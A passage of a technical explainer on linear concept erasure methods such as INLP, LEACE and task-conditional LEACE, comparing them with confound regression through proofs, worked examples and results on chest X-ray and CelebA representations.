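The analyst can use confound values to choose the function, as LEACE does, provided that the function is then fixed and applied to new cases without them. A very flexible function could still carry traces of the confound values in its outputs for the cases used to choose it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) follows this design. It uses confound labels to train an encoder network, but the finished encoder receives only the representation. A decoder network then reconstructs the original representation from the encoder's output and a label. For new cases, the encoder therefore cannot add information about the true label, but the decoder can if it is given that label.

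The inequality limits only the best possible probe, so a label-free edit can make a confound easier to read with a particular probe even though it adds no information. For example, squaring a feature is a fixed function, but it turns a difference in spread into a difference in means, which a linear probe can detect.

Avoiding labels can also mean losing more of the original data. EleutherAI derived a label-free eraser that subtracts much as regression does, but replaces each case's true label with the best estimate of it from the representation. For the 0/1 feature at the start of this section, any label-free eraser can produce only two outputs, one for 0 and one for 1. Group B has slightly more ones than group A, so the group means can match only if the two outputs are the same. The eraser must therefore delete the feature completely to remove a difference of 0.02, whereas regression keeps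 the feature almost intact but reveals everyone's group.

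## Is linear erasure of a feature from a model the same operation?

Linear concept erasure and confound regression both aim for zero covariance between the representation and an unwanted variable. If the developer knows the variable's value for every case, the smallest edit that achieves this is the subtraction that confound regression performs. LEACE, the standard eraser, uses those values only during fitting, so it has to change the representation more.

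### Why developers erase features

One motive for erasing a feature is fairness. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) gives the example of hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. A language model's representation of a job application may contain all three even if the text mentions none. A developer can erase gender from the representation and then train the hiring classifier on what remains.

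Another reason to erase a feature is privacy. Hospitals increasingly share a model's representations of medical images instead of the images, because the representations take up less space and other researchers don't have to compute them. In an example from He and colleagues, a hospital releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. The recipients might also be able to tell from the representations that a patient has had a chest tube fitted, which the hospital did not intend to disclose.

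Researchers also erase features to find out what a model relies on. If erasing grammatical number from a language model makes it worse at choosing verbs, the model probably relied on that feature. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models' predictions, uses LEACE to estimate how much a feature influences a prediction. It applies LEACE only to a dataset about detecting diseases, where erasing a symptom can represent its absence. For a person's gender or occupation, it is unclear what erasure should represent.

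Erasing a feature removes a distinction without favouring either side. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a language model with toxicity erased might no longer be able to tell toxic text from harmless text, and could even produce more toxic text. A developer who wants harmless text needs steering, which moves representations towards a chosen value of the feature.

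### From many projections to one

The first linear erasers worked on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the numbers for "she" from those for "he", did the same for other gendered pairs, and used the differences to find a gender direction. They then removed that direction from words that should be gender-neutral. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information remained.

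Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues replaced the hand-picked word pairs with trained classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the feature and takes its weights as a direction w of length one. It then replaces each representation x with

x − (w·x)w,

which has no component along w, so that classifier becomes useless. A new classifier can usually still find some trace of the feature along another direction, so INLP trains one, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds.

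"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings for the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0% correctly.

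Each round also removes a dimension that may contain other information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, traced the need for many rounds to how INLP chooses its directions. They analysed a support vector machine, which is determined mainly by the cases near the boundary between the classes, so removing its direction can leave most cases in the two classes well separated. Their alternative, mean projection, removes the direction from one class's mean to the other's. One mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 INLP projections, but a neural network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy.

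INLP scored better than mean projection on some tests of word similarity and gender bias. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions. This suggests that INLP's advantage on those tests came from general damage to the embeddings and had little to do with gender.

Simai and colleagues describe R-LACE as a method that searches for the projection that does best against the strongest linear classifier an adversary could train. In 2023, *LEACE* made this search unnecessary by giving a formula for the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness.

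### Why equal means defeat every linear probe

In what follows, X is the representation and Z is the label, meaning the value of the feature to be erased. Suppose that Z is 0 or 1, and that a share p of the cases has Z = 1. *LEACE* proves that these statements are equivalent:

- X is linearly guarded, so no linear probe predicts Z with lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess.
- X has the same mean in both classes.
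- Every number in X has zero covariance with Z.

The last two are equivalent, as an earlier section explained, because the covariance is a positive multiple of the gap between the class means.

The proof that equal means prevent linear prediction uses Jensen's inequality. Because a convex loss curves upwards, the average loss over a set of scores is at least as large as the loss at the average score. For example, suppose a probe gives two cases with Z = 1 the scores −1 and 3. Their logistic losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. If the probe had given both cases the average score of 1, the average loss would have been 0.31.

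Now let s(X) = w·X + b be any linear probe, and let L(s, z) be its loss on a case with label z. Applying Jensen's inequality within each class gives

E[L(s(X), Z)] = Σ P(Z = z) · E[L(s(X), z) | Z = z]
≥ Σ P(Z = z) · L(E[s(X) | Z = z], z).

Because the probe is linear, its average score in a class is w·(class mean) + b. If both classes have mean μ, this average is w·μ + b in both. The last line is therefore the loss of a probe that outputs w·μ + b for every X. So for every linear probe, some constant output does at least as well.

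To prove the converse, start from the best constant guess under the logistic loss, which assigns every case the probability p. The rate at which the loss changes as the probe begins to give X some weight is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z).

If the covariance is not zero, a probe with a small weight in the right direction has a lower loss than the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires zero covariance.

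The argument extends to more than two classes if each has its own zero-or-one column. It extends only partly to a continuous variable such as age, for which zero covariance rules out only linear prediction under squared loss. In the earlier curved example, the residual a² − 1/3 had zero covariance with age but was largest for the youngest and oldest people. A linear probe trained to predict the 90th percentile of age, which also uses a convex loss, would therefore do better than a constant.

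### How LEACE works

Setting every representation to zero would also make the class means equal, so the difficulty lies in changing as little as possible. LEACE minimises the mean squared distance between the original and edited representations, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean of the representations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Reading from the right, LEACE subtracts the mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, makes all the features uncorrelated with variance 1. P then picks out the part that lies along the whitened covariance with the label, Σ^(−1/2)Cov(X, Z). Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. Removing that part in the whitened space and then unwhitening what remains comes to the same thing.

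This example is adapted from one in *LEACE*. Two features, x₁ and x₂, have mean 0, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1. Half the cases have the label +1 and half have −1. The covariance with the label is 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₁ averages 0.5 in the +1 class and −0.5 in the −1 class, while x₂ averages 0 in both.

Take a case with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Here, whitening turns the features into

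(2x₁ − x₂)/√5 and (3x₂ − x₁)/√5,

which are 2.24 and 0. The whitened covariance with the label points in the direction (0.89, −0.45), and the case has a component of 2 along it. Taking that component away leaves (0.45, 0.89), and unwhitening gives (1, 1).

The same steps turn any case (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), so LEACE replaces x₁ with a copy of x₂, which is correlated with x₁ but not with the label. The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Mean projection would instead set x₁ to zero, because the class means differ only in x₁. That also makes the means equal, but the mean squared change is 2.

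INLP would delete everything in this example if it used classifiers fitted by least squares. The best linear prediction of the label is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so the first round removes the difference between the features and leaves both equal to (x₁ + x₂)/2. The class means still differ (0.25 and −0.25), so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only direction left.

### When the label is known for every case

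LEACE must apply the same fixed function to every case, whatever its label. Without that restriction, a smaller edit is possible. Suppose that an edit changes a feature X into X′, and that X′ has zero covariance with the label. The change, D = X − X′, must then contain all of the feature's covariance with the label, so Cov(D, Z) = Cov(X, Z). Since no correlation can exceed 1,

var(D) ≥ Cov(X, Z)² / var(Z).

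The smallest change that reaches this limit is D = b(Z − mean of Z), where b = Cov(X, Z)/var(Z). This b is the slope from confound regression, and X − D is the regression residual plus the feature's original mean. An appendix to *LEACE* proves this result for any number of features and labels, and EleutherAI derives it under the name Oracle LEACE. The edit is the smallest possible however the developer weights changes to different features, because it minimizes the change to each feature separately.

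When the two classes are the same size, the edit shifts every case towards the other class by half the difference between the class means. In the scanner table from the first section, the group means were 5 for scanner A and 8 for scanner B. Oracle LEACE would add 1.5 to everyone scanned on A and subtract 1.5 from everyone scanned on B, giving both groups a mean of 6.5. Confound regression gave both groups a mean of zero, but the two sets of edited measurements are otherwise identical.

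In the two-feature example, Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.5 from x₁ if the label is +1, adds 0.5 if it is −1, and leaves x₂ alone. All four edits give the classes equal means, but they change the data by very different amounts:

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Needs the label of each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | No |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | No |
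| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | No |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ ∓ 0.5, x₂) | 0.25 | Yes |

With a single label, LEACE makes the same subtraction as Oracle LEACE, but with a linear estimate of the label from the representation in place of the true label. This estimate tends to be closer to the average than the true label is, so LEACE also divides the estimate's deviation from the average by R², the share of the label's variance that the representation can linearly explain. This makes LEACE's mean squared change 1/R² times that of Oracle LEACE, or four times as large in the example, where R² is 0.25.

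The gap between LEACE and regression is widest when the representation contains little information about the label. For the 0/1 feature in the previous section, which averaged 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other, R² is about 0.0004. LEACE would replace this feature with a constant, changing it about 2,500 times as much as regression would.

Steering is a variation on the same edit. Singh and colleagues prove that adding the difference between the two class means to every case in one class is the smallest affine change that gives that class the other's mean while leaving the other class alone. With equally large classes, the mean squared change is twice that of Oracle LEACE, because half of the cases move the full distance instead of all of them moving half of it. *MidSteer* (2026), a later framework for affine edits to generative models, also starts from the covariance between the representation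 and the label.

### What differs in practice

A developer needs labels to fit LEACE but not to apply it, so a hiring model can use it on applications from people whose gender is not recorded. This also matters for privacy. Orthogonalization, which He and colleagues describe, is confound regression under another name, and it requires the protected attributes of every case a hospital releases.

Oracle LEACE can add label information to the data it edits because its output depends on each case's true label. A network trained on that data could learn to use this information, so EleutherAI recommends standard LEACE when the edited data will be used for training. It suggests Oracle LEACE mainly for studying a model whose training is finished, since that model can no longer learn to use the added information.

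Standard LEACE destroys much of a representation when there are many variables to erase. It removes one dimension for a two-class feature and up to k − 1 for a feature with k classes. If the number of erased variables reaches the number of dimensions, LEACE can remove every dimension, leaving each case with the same representation. Using it to erase the 602 UK Biobank confounds from 62 measurements of cortical thickness would reduce the measurements to constants, whereas regression would leave most of their variation in place.

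*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) describes this contrast in a study of what medical AI models learn beyond the features doctors use. In one constructed example, a model's representation contains four independent factors. The doctors' features contain one factor exactly and noisy versions of the other three, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact linear erasure of the doctors' features deletes all four factors, because each covaries with those features.

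Regression completely removes only the first factor. For a factor with correlation ρ, the residual still explains 1 − ρ² of the factor's variance, which is 51% for the second factor and 91% for the last two. Tello Ayala and colleagues wanted to completely remove the second factor, which the doctors' features already largely cover, and keep the last two intact. Their method removes only the directions whose correlation with the doctors' features exceeds a chosen threshold.

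LEACE also shares two limits of confound regression. He and colleagues note that its guarantee is exact only for the cases used to fit it. It also does not correct differences in spread or correlation, and a later section considers erasers designed for those.

### Accuracy without a lower loss

A linear rule can predict a feature accurately even when the data are linearly guarded. In the skewed example from earlier, nine in ten people in one group have a value of −1 and the tenth has 9, with the signs reversed in the other group. The two groups have the same mean, so LEACE would return the data unchanged, yet a cut-off at zero puts 90% of people in the correct group.

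Training a probe with the logistic loss does not produce this rule. The probe's average loss is 0.693 if it gives the value a weight of zero. A weight of 0.1 would make it 90% accurate but raise the loss to 0.704. Rarer and larger outliers make the discrepancy worse. If the value is −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the rest for one group, with the signs reversed for the other, the means are still equal and the same rule is 99% accurate.

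Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised this weakness in mean projection. A few outliers can pull a class's mean away from most of its cases, so matching the means leaves most cases in the two classes separated. They proposed matching a multidimensional version of the median instead, and proved that any linear classifier must then make at least a certain number of errors. This median is too slow to compute exactly for representations with hundreds of features, so they still recommended the mean in practice.

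INLP's inventors had defined guardedness by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier do better than always guessing the larger class. That definition has the opposite weakness. If a disease affects 2% of people with one scan result and 20% of people with another, guessing "healthy" for everyone is the most accurate rule, so the scan counts as guarded even though it contains information about the disease.

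### How a classifier with several classes can recover the feature

Developers often erase a feature so that a classifier later trained for another task will ignore it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether erasure has this effect. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model, such as logistic regression or its multiclass extension, softmax regression, can use it to predict the erased feature better than a model that ignores the representation.

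They showed that defining erasure by accuracy limits how much a linear classifier's answers can differ between groups on a two-way task. Suppose the erased feature divides the cases into two equal groups, and no linear classifier can predict the group with more than 52% accuracy. Then any linear classifier for another two-way task will give each answer at rates that differ by at most four percentage points between the groups. Equal means alone do not ensure this. In the skewed example, a classifier that splits the cases at zero gives "positive" to 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

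With more than two possible answers, the protection can fail completely. Imagine two features that always have the same sign in group A and opposite signs in group B. If each sign pattern is equally common within its group and the values are otherwise alike, both groups have a mean of zero on both features. A linear probe therefore learns nothing about the group. Now train a softmax classifier with four classes and these scores:

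| Class | Score | Chosen when | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ | Both are positive | A |
| 2 | −x₁ + x₂ | Only x₂ is positive | B |
| 3 | −x₁ − x₂ | Both are negative | A |
| 4 | x₁ − x₂ | Only x₁ is positive | B |

A case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gets scores of 3, −1, −3 and 1, so the classifier puts it in class 1. Each score is a linear function of the features and has the same average in both groups. But choosing the largest score is not a linear operation, and someone who saw only the chosen class could recover the erased feature, group membership, perfectly.

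Earlier work had assumed that a linear output layer could not do this. The assumption matters for language models because their last layer computes a linear score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on short online biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They used R-LACE to erase gender from the biographies' representations in BERT, a language model. Linear models could then predict gender with accuracy no more than two percentage points above that of always guessing the larger group. The answers of classifiers trained to choose between two professions revealed little about gender.

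They then trained softmax classifiers with between two and 64 classes to produce whatever labels would best reveal gender. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly, which shows that the information was still available to a simple classifier. However, these classifiers were trained to extract gender, and one trained only to predict professions might reveal much less.

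## Why can an erased feature reappear once another variable is known?

An erased feature can reappear because erasure acts on the data as a whole, while someone who knows a second variable can group the cases by its value and examine each group separately. A representation can be useless for predicting the feature across all the data and still predict it perfectly within each group.

In the simplest example, W and Z are two fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. The representation is W XOR Z, which is 0 if the flips match and 1 if they differ:

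| W | Z | W XOR Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. When the representation is 1, Z is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, and the same is true when the representation is 0. The representation and Z are therefore independent, so an eraser has nothing to remove and no probe, however flexible, can predict Z better than chance. But anyone who also knows W can work out Z from the representation, because Z equals the representation when W is 0 and is its opposite when W is 1.

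W can also be another feature of the same representation. A nonlinear probe can then combine the two features, as in the earlier example of a difference in correlation.

Conditional leakage is information about the erased feature that is available among cases with the same value of another variable. In brain imaging, that variable is often which person was scanned.

### Confounds that cancel out across people

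Suppose activity in a brain region rises by 1 unit for every extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time in half of a study's participants, and falls by 1 unit in the other half. If reaction times vary equally in both halves, a single regression fitted to everyone's trials has a slope of zero and removes none of the effect. A classifier trained on one person's trials can still distinguish that person's slow responses from the fast ones. Fitting a separate regression for each participant gives slopes of 1 and −1, and subtracting those lines removes the linear effect in everyone.

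A confound's effects can also cancel across people if it affects everyone's brain in the same way but relates to the task differently from person to person. The science writer Neuroskeptic (2013), in *fMRI*, gives the example of people who imagine apples and bananas. Some find apples easier to imagine, and others find bananas easier. A region that responds to effort will be more active for whichever fruit the person finds harder. Averaged over everyone, the two tasks are equally hard and produce equal activity. But within each person, a classifier can distinguish the two fruits from effort alone, and a researcher might conclude that the region represents fruit.

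The conventional analysis avoids this mistake because it keeps the sign of each person's effect, so differences of +1 and −1 average to zero. Classification accuracy has no sign, so if the classifier is right 70% of the time in both people, the average is still 70%. In *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, Hebart and Baker (2017) call the first kind of analysis directional and the second non-directional. They note that decoding could also be directional if researchers tested whether the same pattern difference recurs across people.

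*Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (2015) notes that a person's true decoding accuracy can never be below chance, although an estimate of it can. A group average reliably above chance therefore shows only that some people in the population have the effect. A confound that affects a minority of participants could be enough to produce a significant result. The paper recommends estimating what share of the population has the effect instead of testing the average.

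Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used functional MRI to record brain activity while people followed different rules for responding to what they saw. Decoding appeared to reveal the rule in parts of the prefrontal cortex, while the conventional analysis found no difference between the rules. Reaction times did not differ between the rules across the group, but they did differ within individuals. When the researchers used regression to control for each person's reaction times, they could no longer decode the rule.

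This is strong evidence that a confound can disappear in the group average and still affect a classifier. It is weaker evidence that reaction time explained the whole result, because the downward bias described earlier may also have contributed. In a reply to the study, *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) tried two ways of removing reaction time from their own data on rules and found that it had a negligible effect on decoding with both. They accept that decoding is more vulnerable to this kind of confound, but do not think this justifies returning to less sensitive methods.

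Some researchers now check for the problem by trying to decode the confound. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, people responded more slowly when the task was about themselves than when it was about someone else. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished the two tasks with 63% accuracy, but it distinguished slow blocks of trials from fast ones with only 52% accuracy, which was not significantly above chance. If the region had responded only to reaction time, slow and fast blocks should have been easier to tell apart than the two tasks.

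Reaction time may still be decodable in some individuals when it can't be decoded across a group. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, a standard group test found that reaction time could be decoded from only 12% of 200 brain regions. The researchers could decode it from many more regions when they accounted for differences between people.

### Why two kinds of guardedness conflict

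Conditional leakage is harder to avoid when the second variable is related to the erased feature. He et al. study this problem using the previous section's example of a hospital that releases representations of chest X-rays. The task label W is 1 if the lung has collapsed, and the feature to be erased, Z, is 1 if the patient has a chest tube.

Chest tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube. He and colleagues call this imputation. Editing the representation cannot prevent it, because it does not use the representation. They measure the association between the two variables by

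β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0),

the difference in the rate of collapsed lungs between images with and without a tube. Someone who guesses from the diagnosis alone achieves an AUC of 1/2 + |β|/2.

The hospital wants the representation to add nothing to that guess. Standard erasers such as LEACE are instead designed to prevent a linear probe from learning anything about the tube from the representations of all patients together. He and colleagues prove that if β is not zero, a representation cannot be linearly guarded both across all patients and within each diagnosis unless it loses its linear information about the diagnosis.

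The proof uses the law of total covariance. For a feature X, let q be the share of cases with W = 1. Among cases with W = w, let μ_w be the average of X, ρ_w the share with a tube, and c_w the covariance between X and Z. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The terms with c₀ and c₁ add up to the average covariance within the two diagnoses. The last term comes from the differences between the diagnoses. As W goes from 0 to 1, the average of X changes by μ₁ − μ₀ and the share with a tube changes by ρ₁ − ρ₀. The covariance of these two averages is the product of the two changes multiplied by q(1 − q), the variance of W.

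If the representation is guarded across all patients, the left side is zero for every feature. If W and Z are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is not zero. If the representation still has linear information about the diagnosis, μ₁ − μ₀ is not zero for at least one feature. When both conditions hold, the last term is not zero for that feature, so the terms with c₀ and c₁ must cancel it. At least one of c₀ and c₁ is therefore non-zero, and a linear probe can predict the tube within that diagnosis. Conversely, if the representation is guarded within both diagnoses, c₀ and c₁ are zero for every feature. The left side then equals the last term, which is non-zero for at least one feature, so the representation is not guarded across all patients.

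Patients with a tube are more often ill, so a feature that tracks the illness should have a higher average among them. Removing this difference in averages has to distort the comparison between patients with the same diagnosis.

### A correction that creates a leak

Suppose a feature averages 0 in patients without a collapsed lung and 2 in patients with one, whether or not they have a tube, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The feature then contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, so its AUC for the tube within each diagnosis is 0.50.

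Now let 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without one show a collapsed lung, so that β is 0.77. The feature averages 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 in the tube group and 2 × 0.11 = 0.22 in the other group. To equalise the groups, confound regression shifts them together by the difference, 1.54. Shifting only the tube group has the same effect:

| Average of the feature | No tube | Tube, before | Tube, after |
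|---|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |
| Collapsed lung | 2 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Whole group | 0.22 | 1.76 | 0.22 |

The overall averages now match, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube average 1.54 standard deviations lower than those without. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by d, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here the AUC is Φ(1.09), or about 0.86, so the correction has created a strong indicator of the tube within each diagnosis, where there was none before.

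It has also made the illness harder to detect in treated patients. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube now differ from patients with neither by 0.46 instead of 2, which lowers the AUC for telling them apart from 0.92 to 0.63.

As in the earlier cases of injection, regression can create this leak because it uses each patient's true label. LEACE does not use the label, so it cannot add information about the tube within a diagnosis. But because there is only one feature here, LEACE would have to replace it with a constant, which would also erase the information about the diagnosis.

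### Why stronger erasure does not help

The same conflict arises with a nonlinear eraser that makes the representation fully independent of the tube. Suppose it also made the representation independent of the tube within each diagnosis. The distribution for patients with a tube would then be a mixture of 88% from the distribution for collapsed lungs and 12% from that for other patients, while the proportions for patients without a tube would be 11% and 89%. Full independence requires these two mixtures to be identical. That is possible only if the distributions for the two diagnoses are identical, so the representation would contain no information about the diagnosis. Researchers in fair classification call this the conflict between independence and separation.

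The erased feature can also reappear when the erasure method keeps more of the task signal. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, equalises the group means while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label. By the formula above, the representation must still covary with the erased feature within a diagnosis whenever W and Z are associated.

The XOR example shows that the absence of an association does not guarantee safety. Linear information can also survive without an association. For example, a tube might raise one feature in patients with a collapsed lung and a different feature in everyone else. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-class feature, so it cannot eliminate both differences.

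### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes the average representation the same with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It allows the averages across all patients to differ as much as the diagnosis implies.

TC-LEACE is ordinary LEACE applied to two new columns in place of Z. The first equals Z − ρ₀ for patients without a collapsed lung, the second equals Z − ρ₁ for patients with one, and each is 0 for everyone else. A feature's covariance with each column is c₀ or c₁ times the share of patients in that group, so erasing both columns sets c₀ and c₁ to zero. Because TC-LEACE is a form of LEACE, it does this with the smallest mean squared change of any affine edit that uses no labels when applied. In the worked case, c₀ and c₁ are already zero, so TC-LEACE would leave the feature unchanged.

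To fit TC-LEACE, the hospital needs each patient's diagnosis and tube status, but it can then apply the same edit to new patients without knowing either. The drawback is that TC-LEACE removes up to two directions instead of one. Its guarantee has the same limits as LEACE's.

### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, in which experts had outlined collapsed lungs and chest tubes. Of these images, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both. The worked case uses these proportions, which give an AUC of 0.886 from knowing the diagnosis alone.

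RAD-DINO, an AI model trained on chest X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained probes for the tube on a second set, and scored the probes on a third. For each split of the data, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network and used the one that did better on validation images.

To measure conditional leakage, they gave the probe the true diagnosis as an extra input. They then calculated the AUC using only pairs of images with the same diagnosis, so that knowing the diagnosis could not help by itself:

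| AUC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The representations edited with LEACE passed two standard audits. The first checks that a linear probe for the tube, trained on the data used to fit the eraser, does no better than chance. Its AUC was exactly 0.5 in every split, as LEACE mathematically guarantees. The second compares a probe's AUC on all images with the AUC achieved using the diagnosis alone. The probe scored 0.804, well below the diagnosis's 0.886, so the representation appeared to add no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

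Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still ranked images with a tube above images without one 77% of the time (AUC 0.77, 95% CI 0.744 to 0.797). Shuffling tube status within each diagnosis in the probe's training data gave an AUC of about 0.58 or less in 97.5% of shuffles, so chance cannot explain the result.

The comparison with the diagnosis did not reveal this leak because only about a fifth of the pairs that contrast a tube with no tube share a diagnosis. The overall AUC depends mainly on the other four fifths. LEACE makes the probe worse at ranking those pairs, which lowers the overall AUC even if the probe still ranks pairs within each diagnosis well.

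LEACE also had the side effect that the worked case predicts. It lowered the linear probe's AUC for a collapsed lung by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between images that differed in tube status. Before erasure, the linear probe distinguished treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.89 for untreated ones. After erasure, the AUCs fell to 0.61 for treated and 0.81 for untreated collapsed lungs, so the untreated ones became easier to distinguish. The nonlinear probe's AUC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still present, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

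TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. Part of the gain came from keeping the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis, since a visible tube makes a collapsed lung likely. But TC-LEACE also did better on images without a tube, with an AUC of 0.854 compared with 0.808 for LEACE. TC-LEACE would still appear leakier in an audit of all images, because it is designed to keep the tube information that can already be inferred from the diagnosis.

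As the table shows, neither method protects much against a nonlinear probe. Even the linear probe remained above chance after TC-LEACE, probably because only about 100 images in the eraser's training data showed a tube without a collapsed lung. That is too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions precisely.

The researchers also fitted the erasers on the same images that the hospital would release, so that estimation error could not weaken the guarantee. After LEACE, the linear probe still had an AUC of 0.564 for patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 for those with one, which is direct evidence that LEACE leaves linear information within diagnoses even when it works exactly as designed. TC-LEACE reduced these AUCs to 0.502 and 0.483. It also protected better against the neural network, with a conditional AUC of 0.655 compared with 0.740 for LEACE, but that is still well above chance.

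### Regression made the leak worse

He and colleagues also tested orthogonalization, the version of confound regression that earlier researchers had proposed for protecting chest X-ray representations. It increased what a neural network could learn about the tube within each diagnosis, for all three AI models that the researchers used to produce representations:

| Model | Conditional AUC, unedited | After regression | Increase |
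|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.067 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.066 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.142 |

He and colleagues attribute the increase to the mechanism in the worked case, where regression subtracts the whole difference between the tube groups, including the part due to the diagnosis. Other forms of injection may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate them.

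The leak after LEACE also appeared with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The neural network's conditional AUC was 0.723 for DINOv2 and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP.

These results all come from one hospital and one pair of variables. The group with a tube but no collapsed lung had only 34 images in each test set. The researchers had also explored the same data before they fixed their hypotheses.

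### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

To find out how far the results generalise, He and colleagues tested four general-purpose image models on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They used 85 pairs of attributes, with associations from 0 to 0.68. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the feature to be erased. The researchers set aside 80% of the people in the dataset until they had settled their hypotheses.

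How well the erased attribute seemed to be hidden depended on the probe. These are the averages over the 85 pairs after LEACE, for probes that did not know the task label:

| Probe for the erased attribute | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Linear, scored on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, held-out data | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, held-out data | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The probes reached an AUC of 0.860 to 0.900 when the researchers gave them the task label and compared only photographs that shared it. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as how far the AUC exceeded 0.5.

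Most of this leakage has little to do with the task label, since a neural network did about equally well without the label. The overall AUC exceeded the conditional one by only 0.003 on average. The photographs are therefore mainly evidence that LEACE leaves nonlinear information. The linear probes provide better evidence of the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness. With representations from the image model CLIP, a linear probe given the task label had a conditional AUC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The formula predicts this rise, because cancelling a stronger association requires more covariance within the task groups.

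The researchers could also predict how much LEACE would harm the task. They used the calculation that gave 0.63 in the worked case, which takes the separation between the task classes before erasure and shifts the groups by the amount needed to equalise their averages. The prediction covers the part of the linear probe's loss that comes from comparing photographs that differ in the erased attribute. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation in that loss across the 85 pairs. For the chest X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, somewhat above the actual 0.128, because LEACE equalises the averages only approximately in new patients.

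He et al. predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this part of the loss across the CelebA pairs, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for the twelve planned tests. The average loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 after LEACE to between 0.004 and 0.007 after TC-LEACE. The p-values for the four models were 0.014 to 0.039 before correction and 0.056 to 0.109 after it.

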